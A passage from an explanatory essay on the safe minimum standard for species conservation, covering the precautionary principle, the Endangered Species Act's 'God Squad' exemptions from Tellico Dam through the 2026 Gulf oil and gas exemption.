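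The trustee analogy supports caution in general better than it supports saving each species. A trustee who sells a farm and buys sound bonds may have preserved the value of the trust. Society can lose a species and still preserve the value of what it holds only if something can replace that species.

Economists who accept weak sustainability believe that machines, knowledge and other investments can usually make up for lost natural resources. Norton observes that, on this view, profits from hunting the passenger pigeon to extinction could have benefited later generations if people had invested them in other sources of food. Advocates of strong sustainability think that nothing can replace some natural resources, so each generation must pass those on. The safe minimum standard falls between these positions. It protects particular resources rather than total wealth, but only at the minimum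 level needed to avoid irreversible loss, and it allows that loss if preventing it costs too much.

Fairness within a generation matters too. Seidl and Tisdell cite the economist Ulrich Hampicke, who asked for whom the cost of conservation was unacceptable. He argued that a fairer distribution of wealth would make the cost bearable in many conflicts in developing countries.

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues applied a related idea to the whole planet by proposing nine "planetary boundaries" for processes such as climate change and biodiversity loss. They set the boundaries they could quantify on the cautious side of a zone of uncertainty, much as Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted society to stay above the critical zone. But their boundaries have no exception for cost, and a planner cannot use a global extinction figure to decide which species to save.

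### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for, or permit, protective action against serious harm before the science is certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* discusses two often-quoted versions. Governments adopted one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the other at the Wingspread conference in 1998.

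| | Safe minimum standard, in Bishop's wording | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of irreversible loss of the resource | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Threat of harm |
| Scope | Renewable resources, especially species | The environment | Human health and the environment |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | Not stated | On the proponent of the activity |
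| Cost limit | Social cost must not be unacceptably large | Measures must be cost-effective | Not stated |

The Rio version requires the least of governments. They can't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone protection, but they can still delay for other reasons. Bishop's rule requires protection unless the cost is too high. Rio's term "cost-effective" doesn't create the same exception. It usually means reaching a goal as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest way to save a species may still be intolerably expensive. The term is closer to Ciriacy-Wantrup's requirement that society meet the standard at minimum total cost.

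In Seidl and Tisdell's view, the standard inherently reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who might damage a resource must first show that the activity is harmless. Critics object that nobody can prove this absolutely. Seidl and Tisdell reply that the law treats who must prove something separately from how strong the proof must be. A regulator could therefore place the burden on developers and still accept good evidence short of certainty. Under Bishop's wording, a developer who failed to prove the project harmless could still argue that protection would cost too much.

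Some philosophers limit the precautionary principle in ways that bring it closer to Bishop's rule. Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the best worst outcome only when four conditions hold: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they give up, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes considered are realistic. Caring little about forgone gains is close to finding the cost tolerable. Requiring realistic outcomes should stop people from winning an argument by imagining a worse catastrophe, although they may still disagree about what is realistic.

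Charles Perrings (1991) proposed a version of the precautionary principle that puts a figure on a project's cost. Bishop and Scott illustrate it with a factory that would pollute a river, harm fishing and wipe out an aquatic species that might hold clues to treating cancer. Officials can use past experience to estimate the expected harm to fishing. They have no usable probabilities for the species, so they imagine possible outcomes and judge how surprised they would be by each. They then take the largest loss they still find believable, called the "focus loss", and add it in full to the expected harm.

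Suppose the expected harm to fishing is $1 million, the focus loss, which is the loss of the cancer treatment, is $50 million, and the factory's benefits are $30 million. The total cost is $51 million, so officials would reject the factory. If they instead gave the loss of the treatment a 5 percent probability, the total would be $3.5 million and they would approve it. The decision depends heavily on what officials find believable. Bishop and Scott note that what seems believable will change as knowledge grows, and think that relying on today's judgment puts too little weight on avoiding irreversible steps. Officials must also put a value on the treatment, which may be impossible.

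### When preservation is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any course that might cause serious harm, forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, banning a pesticide may leave people exposed to malaria, while allowing it may poison wildlife.

Suppose draining a marsh would wipe out a rare frog, but leaving it wet would allow malaria to kill people. The strong precautionary principle forbids both choices. In simple cases like this, the intolerable-cost clause in Bishop's rule avoids the deadlock. Society starts by protecting the frog and counts the deaths as a cost of doing so. If it judges that cost unacceptably large, it drains the marsh.

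The rule gives an answer because it treats the two harms differently. Toman explained that its supporters expect the sacrifices made for protection to be smaller and easier to reverse than the damage protection prevents. That is often true of forgone income, but deaths from malaria are irreversible. When such deaths are at stake, there is less reason to favor protecting the frog by default, and people have to weigh the two losses directly.

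The standard is harder to apply when two species conflict. If an endangered predator feeds on endangered prey, the standard protects both, but saving one may mean losing the other. The exception for intolerable costs doesn't establish which loss is more acceptable, so a planner would need another basis for choosing, such as which animal could survive in captivity.

The clause also does not specify how to treat uncertain costs. If keeping the marsh might cause an epidemic of unknown likelihood, officials must decide whether to count the worst plausible epidemic. If they count the worst case for both the frog and the epidemic, both choices may look intolerable, and Sunstein's problem returns, but if they count it only for the frog, they have favored preservation before weighing the evidence.

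## Who decides that a cost is intolerable, and what has happened in practice?

Bishop's rule doesn't specify who decides that a cost is intolerable. The US Endangered Species Act comes closer to the rule than most laws, and under it a committee of senior officials, Congress and the secretary of defense have each acted to let projects that threatened a species go ahead. Before anyone can judge the cost of protection, someone has to decide how much protection the species needs.

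### How much protection is enough

Some economists have equated the safe minimum standard for a species with its minimum viable population. In 1981 the biologist Mark Shaffer tentatively defined this as the smallest population with a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk is the same every year, that means about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year. Biologists who watched 1,000 such populations for a century would expect to see only one die out, so they have to rely on models to estimate the risk.

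These models have to account for several kinds of chance, because a small population can die out through bad luck in births and deaths, a series of harsh seasons, inbreeding, or a single fire or hurricane. Seidl and Tisdell draw on Hohl and Tisdell (1993), who doubted that minimum viable populations could serve as a standard. Each population differs and would need its own analysis, so in most cases nobody can determine the minimum. Fragmented habitats and pollution add to the uncertainty.

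Even with a perfect model, planners would have to choose how much extinction risk to accept. If they wanted only a 95 percent chance of survival for 100 years, they could accept a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, some fifty times higher than under Shaffer's definition. Biologists can estimate the population needed to meet either target, but they have no biological reason to prefer one target to the other.

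This is another reason to state the standard as a set of practices, as Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed. Seidl and Tisdell cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities sharing a resource generally restrict how, when and where people harvest it, and seldom how much they take. Such rules are easier to enforce than a population target. But a species can still be lost when people follow them, so someone has to keep checking that the practices work.

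### What cost is too high, and for whom

Critics call the intolerable-cost clause vague, since "unacceptably large" could mean almost any amount. Randall and Farmer's "extraordinary decision process" uses a procedure instead of a numerical limit. A society commits to the standard and abandons it only through a decision harder to reach than an ordinary one. Similarly, legislators can amend many constitutions, but not by a simple majority.

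The procedure doesn't specify what the people who run it should count as a cost, or how they should compare a large loss for a few people with a small gain for many.

Suppose protecting a forest would cost 1,000 logging families $20,000 a year each, and 100 million households elsewhere would each value the protection at $1 a year. The total cost is $20 million a year and the total benefit is $100 million. That cost looks tolerable for the nation, but it would ruin many of the families. The families also have a strong reason to fight the decision, while each of the other households has almost no reason to defend it. A yearly payment of 20 cents from each of those households would cover the families' losses.

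Hampicke asks for whom the cost is unacceptable, and the question applies directly to this case. Compensation can make the cost bearable for the people it would otherwise fall on, but if society gives up timber or oil, somebody still has less of it. The families also gain nothing if a government could compensate them but doesn't.

Protection can also fail when landowners aren't compensated for its costs. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied forest plots in North Carolina, where the presence of red-cockaded woodpeckers can prevent an owner from logging. Owners with more of the birds nearby were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them young, before woodpeckers could move in.

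Seidl and Tisdell doubt that maintaining the standard still costs as little as Ciriacy-Wantrup assumed. Conservation problems in the 1950s were mostly local, but environmental damage has since become more extensive, so the standard may now cost much more.

### The Endangered Species Act

Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, five years before Bishop published his wording of the safe minimum standard. Congress never formally adopted the standard, but the Act came to have a similar structure, with a duty to avoid extinction and an exception for cost. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they carry out, fund or permit is likely to jeopardize a listed species or damage its critical habitat, the areas designated as essential to its conservation.

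At first, the Endangered Species Act allowed no exception to federal agencies' duty to avoid jeopardizing listed species. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the Tellico Dam, which the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had almost finished on the Little Tennessee River. The government had already spent more than $100 million on the project, but the reservoir would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Court held that Congress had meant to reverse the trend toward extinction "whatever the cost", and it found nothing in the Act that let it weigh the fish against the dam.

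Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which soon acquired the nickname "God Squad". Its permanent members are the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The president also appoints a member from each affected state. Under the statute, at least five members must vote for an exemption, and they must find that:

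- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
- it is of regional or national significance;
- neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources that the Act forbids while consultation is under way.

The committee must also order measures to reduce the harm, such as breeding the species in captivity or buying habitat.

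The committee resembles Randall and Farmer's extraordinary decision process in its senior members, formal record and five-vote threshold. But its second criterion is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to Bishop's clause. Members compare the benefits of two courses of action, with the word "clearly" giving the species some advantage, and don't have to find that the cost of protecting the species would be intolerable.

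### The committee's first three cases

The committee considered the Tellico Dam in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt it. Charles Schultze, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out that the dam was about 95 percent complete and that its benefits still didn't justify the cost of finishing it. By his reasoning, society gave up nothing by protecting the snail darter, so the members didn't have to decide how much the fish was worth.

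Congress overruled them later that year. Supporters of the dam added an exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed it, and the reservoir filled. The exemption needed only an ordinary majority, and Congress made none of the findings that the committee would have had to make to grant one.

The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and they later found more populations. The government took it off the endangered list in 2022. Ava Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025) then concluded from genetic and anatomical evidence that the fish is a population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. Nobody involved in 1978 could have known that the dam threatened less than it appeared to.

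In the Grayrocks case, decided at the same meeting, the committee granted an exemption for a Wyoming dam that threatened to reduce water flow to whooping crane habitat on the Platte River in Nebraska. The dam's backers had already settled with Nebraska and conservation groups, agreeing to limits on water use and a $7.5 million trust fund for the habitat, and the committee made those terms a condition of the exemption. The wild flock that migrates through the area has since grown to more than 500 birds. The settlement doesn't account for all of that growth, but the case shows that a project can be exempted without abandoning the species it threatens.

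The third case concerned the northern spotted owl. The Bureau of Land Management asked the committee to exempt 44 timber sales in Oregon, and in May 1992 the committee exempted 13 of them by five votes to two. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the law forbade such contacts and ordered a hearing into the allegations. The bureau, by then under President Clinton, withdrew its request.

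Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*, a statement from an environmental law group, says a court overturned the owl exemption, but Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, reports that the request was withdrawn. Withdrawal is the more exact description, because the court ruled on the committee's procedure and did not decide whether the timber was worth the risk to the owl.

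The committee had only three cases in its first 47 years, partly because most conflicts end earlier, when an agency changes its project after consulting government biologists. The process is also slow and demanding, which discourages applications. The small number of cases therefore doesn't establish that protection is rarely too expensive, and it doesn't measure the costs that private landowners bear without reaching the committee.

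### Looking for excessive harm

The Act also requires officials to consider the economic impact of designating a species' critical habitat, though they list the species on biological grounds alone. They can leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless leaving it out would cause the species to go extinct.

Robert Berrens and colleagues (1998) used this provision to apply the safe minimum standard in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*. They studied endangered fish in the Colorado River basin and the smaller Virgin River basin, where protection could restrict water use for farms, cities and hydroelectric power. They asked whether these restrictions would harm the regional economy badly enough that officials should make an exception.

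To answer this, they used general equilibrium models, which represent how a region's households and industries trade with one another. An economist runs such a model with and without the restrictions and compares total output and employment. If farmers receive less water, for example, they grow less and hire fewer people, but some of the workers and money move to other industries, so counting only the farmers' losses would overstate the harm to the region. In both basins, the economic effects were small compared with the regional economy and did not justify an exception.

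The method lets officials test whether a cost is "unacceptably large" without putting a price on the fish. The result depends heavily on the size of the region, though. A loss of $10 million is only 0.1 percent of a $10 billion economy, but if it falls on 200 farm families, they lose an average of $50,000 each. The models also don't show what percentage is small enough, so officials have to set that limit.

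### The Gulf exemption of 2026

On March 31, 2026, the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. This was its third exemption, after ordinary ones in 1979 and 1992, and its first on national-security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Under Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. The committee explained its reading of that provision in its Federal Register order, *Endangered Species Committee* (2026).

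| | Ordinary exemption | National-security exemption, as the committee read the law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | A federal agency, a state governor or a permit applicant | The secretary of defense |
| What the committee must find | The four ordinary criteria | Nothing beyond the secretary's finding |
| How much choice it has | Members vote on the evidence | It must grant the exemption |
| Measures to reduce harm | It must order them | It need not order any |

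The Congressional Research Service thinks the statute leaves it unclear whether the ordinary process still applies after such a finding.

The animal most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. In a 2022 assessment, NOAA's National Marine Fisheries Service estimated that 51 remained. In May 2025 it found that the oil and gas program could jeopardize the whale's survival without precautions, and it required measures to prevent ship strikes. Companies had followed these requirements and continued drilling. An ordinary application would have struggled to meet the first criterion because the government had already identified an alternative under which the industry could operate.

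Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth based his finding on lawsuits by environmental groups challenging the 2025 assessment. He argued that if a court struck it down, oil and gas production in the Gulf could stop. He said this would hurt military readiness and help adversaries such as Iran, with which the United States was at war. Brown reports that the Gulf supplies about 2 million barrels of oil a day, almost 15 percent of the national total, and that Iran was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth also argued that constant litigation discouraged long-term investment.

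He acknowledged that production faced no immediate halt, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. But he thought it necessary to remove the danger of one "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". The danger had some basis, because in August 2024 a federal court in Maryland struck down the previous assessment and the industry warned that operations could stop. The court then postponed the effect of its ruling until May 2025, and the fisheries service finished a replacement in time to avoid a gap.

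Critics replied that he had shown no real conflict between the whale and the oil. Groups represented by Earthjustice objected in their lawsuit that the finding relied on what a court might do. The head of Healthy Gulf, a conservation group, told Legal Newsline that no government had used the national-security provision in nearly 50 years, even during much larger wars. Earthjustice also pointed out that each earlier case had involved one project and one species, while this exemption covered a whole industry and could affect at least 20 listed species.

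A complete halt could well be an intolerable cost. At an assumed price of $60 a barrel, the Gulf's oil brings in about $44 billion a year. But that was the cost of a possible court order. Protecting the whale cost much less, since companies were already taking the required precautions and still producing oil. Hegseth considered the worst plausible outcome for oil supplies, but the committee's order contains no similar assessment of losing the whale. An exception for cost gives a species little protection if officials can invoke it without weighing the cost against the loss of the species.

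The exemption may also last far longer than the emergency. It covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, for as long as the activities continue. The fisheries service assumed that a lease could remain active for 40 years, so some drilling could be exempt until about 2069. Bishop's clause excuses a society from protecting a species while the cost is unacceptably large, so it gives no obvious reason to continue the exemption after oil supplies recover.

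None of this tests Bishop's rule directly. Congress wrote the national-security provision as a separate exception, and neither Hegseth nor the committee claimed to be judging whether the social cost of saving the whale was unacceptably large. We also can't tell from the episode how the committee would have voted under the ordinary criteria. The episode is still relevant to the extraordinary decision process, because such a process restrains officials only if they can't bypass it. Congress bypassed it for Tellico by passing a law, and in 2026 the Act already contained a provision that allowed this. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that later governments could use the same provision for water projects or fishing.

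The whale still has some protection. The committee's order keeps the precautions in the earlier assessments, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies. Stevenson (2026), in *What 'God Squad' exemption?*, reports that the fisheries service insisted in April that federal rules would continue to protect endangered species in the Gulf, although some environmentalists were unsure which rules remained. The Harvard program found it unclear how anyone could enforce the measures against ship strikes under the Endangered Species Act once the activities were exempt from it.

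In June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the lawsuit over the 2025 assessment because the exemption had made it moot, as Farah (2026) reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*. The dispute over the exemption itself has mostly been about which court should hear the challenges. The Natural Resources Defense Council filed in Washington, and an industry group filed in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A random draw sent the appeals to the Fifth Circuit, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order* kept them there in June.

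District courts dismissed three other challenges in November. In the last ruling, on November 23, Judge Rudolph Contreras held that Congress had reserved such cases for the appeals courts, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026). He did not decide whether the exemption was lawful, which leaves that question to the Fifth Circuit.
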